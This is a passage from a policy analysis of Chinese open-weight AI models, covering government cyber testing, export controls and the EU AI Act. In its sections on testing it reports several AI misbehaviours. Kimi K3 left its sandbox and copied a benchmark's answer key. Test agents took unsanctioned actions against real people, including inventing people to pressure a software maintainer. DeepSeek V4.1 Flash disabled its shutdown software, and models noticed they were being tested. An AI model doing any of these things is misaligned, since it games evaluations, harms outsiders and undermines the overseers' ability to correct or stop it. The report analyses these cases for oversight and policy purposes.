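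These measures limit what a hijacked model can do, and they would work equally well for an American one. They are less effective against censorship, because censored answers look normal. They also require staff with the time to maintain them. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies and utilities to ignore security to cut costs (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). DoorDash is a counterexample, but it is a large technology company, and he may be thinking more of organizations like small water utilities.

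### American open-weight alternatives

The committees' main remedy is a national programme to build better American open-weight models. The government would provide computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would be early customers. Developers would also get lawful access to leading American models for training. Uren supports the plan but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose this access, since it would let competitors distil their models legally.

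Other proposals would have the government do less. In early September, Congress advanced a bill, probably the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicity alone is unlikely to change much, because companies choose Chinese models for their price and performance. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that an industry letter of 27 July on open-weight models did not mention China. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that many of these models run on, took a similar line, saying that excellent open-source models "should be used".

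The Manhattan Institute proposes protecting leading laboratories from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Customers could then plan around the next American release, and competing hosts would push the price down towards the cost of computing. The licences would also matter, because only 29 percent of American open models above 20 billion parameters have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 81 percent of Chinese ones.

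Choosing a model to release is difficult because it must be better than the Chinese alternatives, safe to publish and not so valuable that the laboratory refuses the deal. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow. In cybersecurity, it may span only a few months of progress, since GLM-5.3 roughly matched the best closed models of early 2026 and Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release that April. A laboratory could widen the range by leaving out offensive cyber skills, but it would still be giving away something close to what it sells. Because the proposal is voluntary, the antitrust protection would have to be worth more to the laboratory than the lost sales.

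### Disclosure and limits on government use

The committees also recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. A hospital buying a chatbot built on Qwen, for example, would learn its origin and could look up Qwen's test results. This is cheaper than a ban and leaves the decision to the buyer. But suppliers can list only the components they know about, and the public records of how models are related have many gaps.

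A US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order, signed on 24 July and made public in October, already requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside tools built on its models. Agencies can request exceptions, and DHS must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

Most of the stated reasons concern DeepSeek's servers, accounts and phone app. They justify removing the app, but have little bearing on a tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server. For those tools, DHS relies on its warning that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. CAISI's hijacking results would have been a stronger reason.

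The committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a rule depends on disclosure, because contractors cannot remove models they do not know they have. CNAS opposes both a general ban and doing nothing. It wants government and industry to gather better evidence about the risks while Washington acts directly against China's developers.

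### Dependence on American models

For most of the world, the best American models are foreign too. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) looks at the rivalry from Singapore, where both countries' models are foreign. A Singaporean company that uses a closed American model may have to send its data abroad, cannot examine the weights and can suddenly lose access.

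Some users have already lost access to models made abroad. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports that Anthropic suspended its top models after an American export control order. This was probably the same episode as the summer's brief ban on overseas access to Fable 5. Neither the American nor the Chinese government can take back a copy of Qwen already on a server in Singapore. To benefit fully, though, a company running that copy would need its own hardware, which would probably contain American chips.

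In Singapore, where many people speak Chinese, an agency that tested Kimi K2 Thinking only in English would underestimate the censorship that some residents encounter. The model's measured agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points was 7 percent in English and 26 percent in Chinese.

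## What government testing after release can show

A government can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. The American testing body, CAISI, or its British counterpart, AISI, can download the weights and test them on its own servers as often as it likes. By then everyone else can download them too, so a worrying result comes too late to stop the model from spreading.

Developers of closed models can voluntarily give government testers access before launch, and can still add safeguards or hold the model back if the testers find a problem. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and late that year they published pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to UK AISI's list of publications. Trusted testers also get versions without the developer's cyber filters, which ordinary customers can't use. But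 this access lasts only as long as the developer agrees to it. CNAS (2025) expected voluntary information-sharing to be insufficient as companies came to have more to lose from transparency.

### The tests so far

By 17 August 2026, CNAS counted five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. That matches the first five rows of this table.

| Model | Service opened | Weights published | Government report | Days from weights to report | Successor already out? |
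|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | At least 28 for V3.1 | Yes, for R1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 at most | No |
| GLM-5.2 | By 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | No, but a rival, Kimi K3, had launched the day before |
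| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 4 days before the weights | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Late August or 4 September 2026 | A finding by NIST, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these dates are approximate. TechRepublic reports that CAISI's first study counted DeepSeek V3.1's OpenRouter traffic in the four weeks after its release, so the model had been out for at least 28 days. For V4 Pro, CAISI gives the day it published the results but says only that it ran the tests in April.

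The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, but NIST (2026) published it on 17 July. It gives Z.ai's stock market value on 17 July, so CAISI was still editing it that day. The tests may therefore have taken about three weeks, with another nine days before the results were public. AISI published its own comparison of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro the same month.

The evidence on GLM-5.3 is thinner. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a NIST finding about the model's cyber ability but does not give the finding's date. Ding and Anderson date the release of the weights to August, while Interconnects dates it to 4 September. As of late November, AISI's list of publications included no test of any Chinese model after Kimi K3.

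### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until the weights were published, outsiders could use the model but not download it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

CAISI had tested the DeepSeek models and GLM-5.2 on downloaded weights. For Kimi K3, the testers presumably used a hosted copy, but they do not name the host or say whether Moonshot gave them special access. They say only that the "hosting setup" led them to run a selective set of tests. They may have held some tests back because whoever runs the server could read private test questions. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it avoided Z.ai's own service and warned that results from such a service might differ, especially on safeguards.

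The two agencies found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2. It never gained full control of the target in the 41 exploit-building tasks, though it completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because the rating comes from a single benchmark.

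Moonshot released the weights on schedule. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports the release date as 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the release came after the assessment, but gives no date. When the agencies updated their page on 12 August, they still called the results preliminary.

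The report therefore appeared four days before the weights, which gave defenders time to act on it. They had this time only because Moonshot launched the service first, which other developers might not do. Z.ai also launched its service first with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners that Z.ai had vetted. AISI published nothing on the model during those two weeks.

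### The reported escape from AISI's test environment

In early August, the American security company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3 had escaped a sandbox developed by AISI, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. A sandbox is a computer environment that isolates a model from outside systems during a test. Some later accounts, including Ding and Anderson's, can give the impression that the model escaped from AISI's own systems.

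Frontier Security ran the test using software that AISI gives away, and AISI took no part. According to Insurance Journal (2026), an AISI representative said that the software had no inherent vulnerability, that the problems came from how Frontier had configured it, and that the company had offered no evidence for its claims.

The Next Web (2026) gives the fullest account. Frontier was testing Kimi K3's defensive skills in a sandbox that a configuration mistake had left connected to the internet. The model explored its surroundings, got online, copied the benchmark's answer key from the code-sharing site GitHub and read the solution, but it did not attack anyone.

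"Escape" is therefore a strong word for the incident, which is better evidence of how a test can go wrong than of hacking skill. A scoring program that checked only the final answer would have recorded a success. On 21 July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations. Cutting off the internet would not stop a model from using code it memorized in training, as GLM-5.3 did in the tests Help Net Security describes, so testers also have to read how a model reached its answer.

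AISI had its own incident that summer, separate from Frontier's. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test of seven models over 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

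Those agents did not break out of the sandbox either. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to test the limits of what the models could do. It found no real-world harm from the agents' actions, and has since begun to tighten internet access and build live monitoring for its tests. These precautions could make future tests slower to set up.

### Abilities that appear after the test

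A test measures a model with particular weights, tools and limits on computing power, all of which users of an open-weight model can change. For example, they can train the model further, which can improve its performance. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by noze, quotes Z.ai as saying that the GLM-5.3 model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training.

My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* cites Z.ai's own figures, in which this training raised the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. Z.ai released the new model 28 days after CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results. CAISI's measurements were correct, but they could not show how far the same base model could improve with more training. To make that improvement, an outsider would have needed a training operation something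 like Z.ai's, which few attackers have.

Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that a developer tried to leave out. AISI tested open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Protein models differ from language models, so the result may not apply to language models that Chinese developers have reportedly stripped of hacking skills. Still, it suggests that a government should try to train the skill back in before calling such a model safe.

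Published weights make that kind of test possible without the developer's help, but CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

### Tools and computing budgets

More computing power can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. CAISI limits each attempt at some tasks to a million "weighted" tokens. It counts every token the model writes in full, each new input token at 23 percent and all input, including repeats, at 2 percent:

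budget used = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new. It uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens and has almost reached its limit. A fixed limit makes the comparison between models fair, but a determined attacker can use more. Kimi K3 had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at AISI's network. The hacking group Vapor Panda used about 14 times that many in a single intrusion, although repeated text may be counted differently in the two figures.

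AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. A new program such as ARTEX can similarly change the measured ability of a model that testers examined months earlier. Retesting older models with new tools would reveal some of these changes, but it would take time that testers could have spent on new models.

### Derivatives and rare triggers

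No institute could test every derivative. At 180 to 210 a day, 5,600 to 6,500 new Qwen derivatives would have appeared in the 31 days between GLM-5.2's release and CAISI's report. Most are probably conversions or minor changes that behave much like the original. The worrying ones have been deliberately changed to behave differently, and their makers may not publish them.

Even format conversions need checking. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users, and confirmed that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. These results are good evidence about the 8-bit version but little evidence about a 2-bit copy on someone's laptop.

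Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out than weak performance. If a fault appears with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 runs without the fault, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of the kind tested. This result does not rule out a backdoor whose trigger is a phrase missing from the test set.

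Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models in a few months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

The Chinese safety group Fangcun AI had the same difficulty in October when it tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when it was warned only that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 percent when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested and might behave differently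 in ordinary use.

### Warnings, purchases and baselines

Tests after release can still help defenders if the results show what an attacker could now do. The Kimi K3 report warned about small, poorly defended networks and listed what the simulation left out, such as active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. A company can use this information to decide which protections to prioritize.

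A general warning does not show a company which of its programs has a flaw. Z.ai's work before releasing GLM-5.3 was more specific. The company says that, after expert review, it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Only 53 were public when it announced this, because it was still notifying the projects. A government institute with early access could do similar work, but it would also need software makers to fix the flaws quickly.

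Late tests may be more useful to buyers than to defenders, because buyers often choose between models that have been out for some time. In CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2, none of 31 public attacks worked. An automated system that kept searching for better attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed American ones. A buyer who had read only the 2025 results for DeepSeek might have assumed that all Chinese models were easy to hijack.

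Advice on price goes out of date even faster. In September 2025, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. Seven months later, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

For many Chinese models, a government report may be one of very few published safety results. SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine Chinese developers and found model-specific safety results for 31 (3.6 percent), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the releases had results at or before launch. The companies may have run private tests, and the study did not give comparable figures for American developers.

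Each report also provides a baseline for the next. Because CAISI had already tested GLM-5.2, the two agencies could show within a week that Kimi K3 was a step up in cyber ability. Without those results, they would have had to rely on comparisons with closed models or on the developers' claims.

Politicians have mostly used the results to judge whether the US is ahead of China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that a year of evaluations showing Chinese models behind has done little to change the belief that China is catching up or winning. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that what models can do is a more pressing question than which country leads. That is surely right for anyone defending a network, since a bank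 learns more from hearing that a downloadable model can complete a 32-step intrusion than that it is eight months behind an American one.

### Keeping pace with releases

CAISI has been taking about a month to report on each new open-weight model. That is fast for a technical study, but if interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, nearly three-quarters of that time has passed when a report comes out after 31 days. GLM-5.2 was still Z.ai's latest flagship when CAISI published its report, but the strongest Chinese model, Kimi K3, was already available.

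The gaps between reports are a bigger problem. CAISI published nothing on a new Chinese flagship for 140 days, from 12 December 2025 to 1 May 2026, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both came out in that time. The public record for autumn 2026 looks similar. DeepSeek, Tencent and Moonshot all released new models, and Tom's Hardware described Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model in late November. But the only known government finding on a newer model is NIST's on GLM-5.3.

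A month's delay in publishing test results does less harm when companies are slow to adopt a model. A report published a month after DeepSeek V3.2's release would have come before nearly all of its downloads. The delay helps attackers more than it hurts careful buyers, because attackers can start using the model on the first day.

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) is a study of the national security risks of Chinese AI. According to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, it proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. The assessment would cover weaknesses such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking.

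The Kimi K3 test suggests that deadline would be difficult but not unreasonable. Two institutes working together needed seven days for a partial cyber assessment. In 72 hours, CAISI could probably run a fixed set of automated tests prepared in advance, then publish fuller results weeks later. It could not do much fine-tuning or read many transcripts carefully within the 72 hours. A fast report with no worrying findings might also reassure people more than it should.

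The institutes can therefore keep up with a handful of leading models if they choose them well and start testing as soon as a service opens. Outside groups can test some of the others. Fangcun tested the October version of V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's ordinary public service, and its results were public ten days after that version came out. But its tests began on 4 October, 13 days before the release, so some may have been run on an earlier version.

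### Shared work among institutes

The Kimi K3 report shows the clearest gain from cooperation so far. It combined an exploit-building benchmark that CAISI had already used on GLM-5.2 with AISI's simulated network, so the two agencies covered different kinds of attack in one week. Shared software makes such cooperation easier. CAISI runs many of its tests in Inspect, AISI's free testing program, and rebuilt ExploitBench to work with it.

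Separate tests of the same model are also useful, because similar results from two teams using different tests are more convincing than a result from one. In the summer of 2026, CAISI and AISI each tested GLM-5.2 and found its cyber ability comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, in AISI's case on its shorter tasks. The drawback is that duplicate testing takes time the teams could have spent testing something else.

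International cooperation has produced more agreement about methods than test results for particular models. AISI extended its partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. In July it reported on a Seoul meeting of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where national institutes discussed best practice. An international exercise in 2025 tested agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information.

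AISI's list of publications includes no joint test of a new Chinese flagship model with any partner except CAISI. The institutes could cover more models by dividing them up, and each could test in its own languages, which matters most for detecting censorship.

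## Which governments can require testing or stop a release

Only the Chinese government can reliably stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights. Other governments can set conditions for selling the model in their markets, pressure the companies that host it, and tell their own agencies not to use it. No government can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

| Where a government acts | Main legal basis | What it can require | Effect once copies exist |
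|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at home | Chinese service rules and technology export controls; American export controls | A security assessment, a licence or a halt | None on existing copies |
| Entry to its market | EU AI Act; American state laws | Documents, the developer's own safety tests, withdrawal from sale | Still reaches companies that sell products built on the model |
| Hosts and clouds | American rules on foreign technology and advanced chips | Removal of a model, limits on rented chips | Mirrors and private servers keep working |
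| Users | Procurement rules, criminal law | Removal from government systems, punishment for misuse | Depends on finding the model |

### China's rules for public AI services

China already requires tests before some AI products launch. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it opens a service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires that at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of test questions be acceptable, and that the model refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse.

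The tests mostly cover content, including political content, so a model could pass and still be good at writing exploits. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that uploads weights to a foreign website but runs no such service. However, the best-known developers do run these services and need to stay on good terms with the regulator.

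Webster thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop a company from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, six of these would be prohibited and 17 restricted.

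The catalogue dates from 2001 and is based on China's Foreign Trade Law. The government has used it to restrict software before. In August 2020 it added speech recognition and personalised recommendation technology while the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) reports that exporters of restricted technology needed a letter from the authorities before negotiating and a final permit before transferring it, even within one company.

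The most important new item for open-weight developers is the "core technology" of large models, which includes weights, training checkpoints, source code and architecture. A model needs to meet only one of three conditions to be restricted:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

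No released Chinese model had met the computing condition by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

Mixture-of-experts models explain much of the gap between size and computing power, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 95 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. The model still passes the size threshold, because all 2.4 trillion parameters count. ChinaTalk lists only three other Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

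The ranking condition could cover many more models. The draft names no ranking organisation, and rankings often differ. Hall cites a Mozilla finding that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. If officials had relied on that list, all seven would have needed a licence, whatever their size.

The ministries also want to prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, changes it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI technology that helps find vulnerabilities would need a licence if it exceeded certain benchmark scores. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think it may matter whether a product is mainly meant for a sensitive use. A general model such as GLM-5.3 is meant for programming but can also build exploits, so its developer could not be sure which rule applied.

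A model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" could not be exported either, and one trained on "important data" would need an export licence. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Developers would be exempt from the licence rule if the data could be obtained legally and publicly, or if it made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data and they met some further conditions. The rule covers the finished model, so it would apply even if the data never left China.

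### How the draft treats published weights

The catalogue would exempt AI technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers, so anyone could keep sharing DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3. The exemption may not cover a new model, because its weights are not public until the developer publishes them, and publishing them abroad may itself be the export.

The ministries propose "automatic" licences for new open releases. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reproduces the commerce ministry's answers to questions, describes a system in which exporters can go ahead almost as soon as they file. Because developers would still have to file, the ministry would know about each large release in advance and could later make approval less automatic without a new law. The ministry has not published all the details of this procedure, according to Akin's *New Chinese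 Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The procedure would apply only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a prohibited one.

The same model would face different rules depending on how it reaches a foreign customer:

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
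| Small version that runs on a phone or computer | Not an export of the model |
| Weights given to a foreign customer | Export that needs a licence |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may apply |
| New open release | Automatic licence may apply |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt |

Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a developer that keeps the intellectual property but hands over the weights is still exporting technology, since the customer can now run the model without the developer. They also warn that the ministry has not defined small on-device versions. A company therefore can't assume that a compressed model qualifies just because it is marketed as one.

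Public comments closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed, so none of the bans or licences had taken effect.

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register any export of a listed technology, including exports already under way. Companies judge for themselves whether they need to register. The cases that require registration are selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner. An open licence lets people abroad use a model, so publishing weights may count. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be intended to cover open releases. It adds that no earlier revision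 of the catalogue came with interim registration.

### Is Beijing closing its models?

Some observers think the Chinese government will decide that strong open models are too dangerous. Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that China might "make the same calculation as the US" as its models approached Mythos in cyber and biological risk. The best evidence for this view came in November, when Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen without weights and other developers reduced their models' hacking skills. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these skills as strategic assets. An official at China's main economic planning body said the agency was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

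The thresholds will also matter more as models grow. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan to exceed 2 trillion. If the catalogue stays as proposed, nearly every Chinese flagship model could soon need some kind of licence, though the ministry says it will remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

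The other reading is that Beijing only wants to be able to stop releases later if needed. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that the government "isn’t shutting off the outflow now" but is showing that it can. State media describe the draft in similar but friendlier terms. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) emphasises the automatic licences and the exemption for public technology.

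Supporters of this interpretation can also quote Xi Jinping, who told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source and openness. Webster warns against reading too much into the line, because Chinese planners used the same phrase in 2017, before modern language models existed. Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and ended by urging better protection against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and security and has not yet decided how to balance them.

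Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using open models, because running the best ones takes millions of dollars of hardware and people in China must verify their identity to get online. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. When he wrote in August, American and British testers had rated Chinese models well behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. GLM-5.3 then came much closer, and in October the ministry justified its draft partly by citing the danger that hostile groups might obtain AI hacking tools. This sequence fits Webster's prediction, but the proposal also covers memory chips and solar panels, so hacking can't be its only purpose.

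Alibaba's decision is limited evidence of a government order, because the company had kept earlier top models, such as Qwen3-Max, closed for commercial reasons and sells access to them through its cloud. Ding and Anderson report the timing but no instruction from Beijing. The evidence would be stronger if a developer with no cloud business, such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, withheld a flagship model.

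The second reading fits the evidence better as of early December 2026. Even so, the draft would make closed models slightly more attractive, because developers would need a licence to publish weights but not to serve foreign customers through an API. In the short term, it may instead encourage open releases. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, since anything already public will be exempt. If Beijing refused or delayed an "automatic" licence, that would be the clearest sign that it had started to use the new power.

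### American controls on American models

The United States briefly had a rule on exporting model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule put the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations on the export control list. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to many countries. The rule exempted published weights, because American export law generally does not control information that anyone can obtain. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model.

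A developer could therefore have escaped the control by publishing the model's weights. This makes some sense, because a licence can keep secret weights from leaving the country but has no effect once they are on a public website. The Chinese draft treats old models the same way. The main difference is that it asks developers to file before they publish a new one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The formal repeal seems to have come much later. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, lists the repeal among the changes in a November 2026 American chip rule.

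The US government has since restricted closed models by direct order. In June 2026, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). The department had revoked the order by 6 July, when 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a Shenzhen government trade bulletin, reported the news in a headline.

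The order could work because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If the weights had been public, foreigners shut out of Anthropic's service would have moved to another host. American export law does not let the US government control what Moonshot or Z.ai publishes from China.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of these developers does not depend on where they are based. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report on their tests before they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about serious incidents. California does not approve releases or run the tests itself.

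The largest Chinese models were trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the threshold. The law counts both the first training run and later fine-tuning by the same developer, so a developer could exceed the threshold gradually. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets the same computing threshold. Neither law would have covered Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 if Epoch's estimates are right, even though testers found both models capable of serious cyberattacks.

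### Entry to the European market

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Offering a model through an API or as a direct download counts as placing it on the market, so a Chinese developer can come under the Act without opening an office in Europe.

Every such provider must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of closed models must also prepare technical documents for regulators and customers. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU to keep the documents and answer the authorities.

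Open-weight developers don't have to prepare the technical documents or appoint a representative if their licence is free and open. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, published guidelines in July 2025 that exclude licences that allow only research or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Some Chinese developers could therefore lose the exemption because of their new conditions for large companies.

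The exemptions also end when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and a developer can argue that its model is safe despite passing the threshold. A provider above the line must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce serious risks;
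- report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

This threshold is a tenth of California's, so it does cover the largest Chinese models. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would pass it after about 17.5 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek-R1 probably doesn't reach it. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, not counting the later training that turned it into R1.

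The computing threshold is a rough guide to danger because a developer can add hacking skill with comparatively little extra training, as Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The Commission could fill this gap with its power to designate smaller models, but officials would first need evidence about the model and might get it only after the release.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At DeepSeek's current revenue, its maximum fine would be €15 million. Models that entered the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

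Collecting a fine from a company with no European office would be difficult. Alibaba has more to lose than a startup that only uploads model files, because it has cloud customers in Europe. Developers can show they are willing to comply by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

A developer may exclude the EU in its licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market takes on the duties of the model's provider. This keeps someone in Europe responsible, but that company may know little about how the model was trained.

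An order from the European Commission to withdraw a model could close the developer's service in Europe, but downloaded copies would keep working. Criminals could go on using those copies, so the order would mainly affect legitimate businesses, such as banks and software companies, which would not want to build on a withdrawn model.

European regulators can act faster against apps by using privacy law. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order did not affect downloaded copies of R1.

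### Hosts and model websites

The US government has a stronger legal tool against hosts than against foreign developers. Under a 2019 executive order on the technology supply chain, the Commerce Department can prohibit transactions involving technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, including China. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States.

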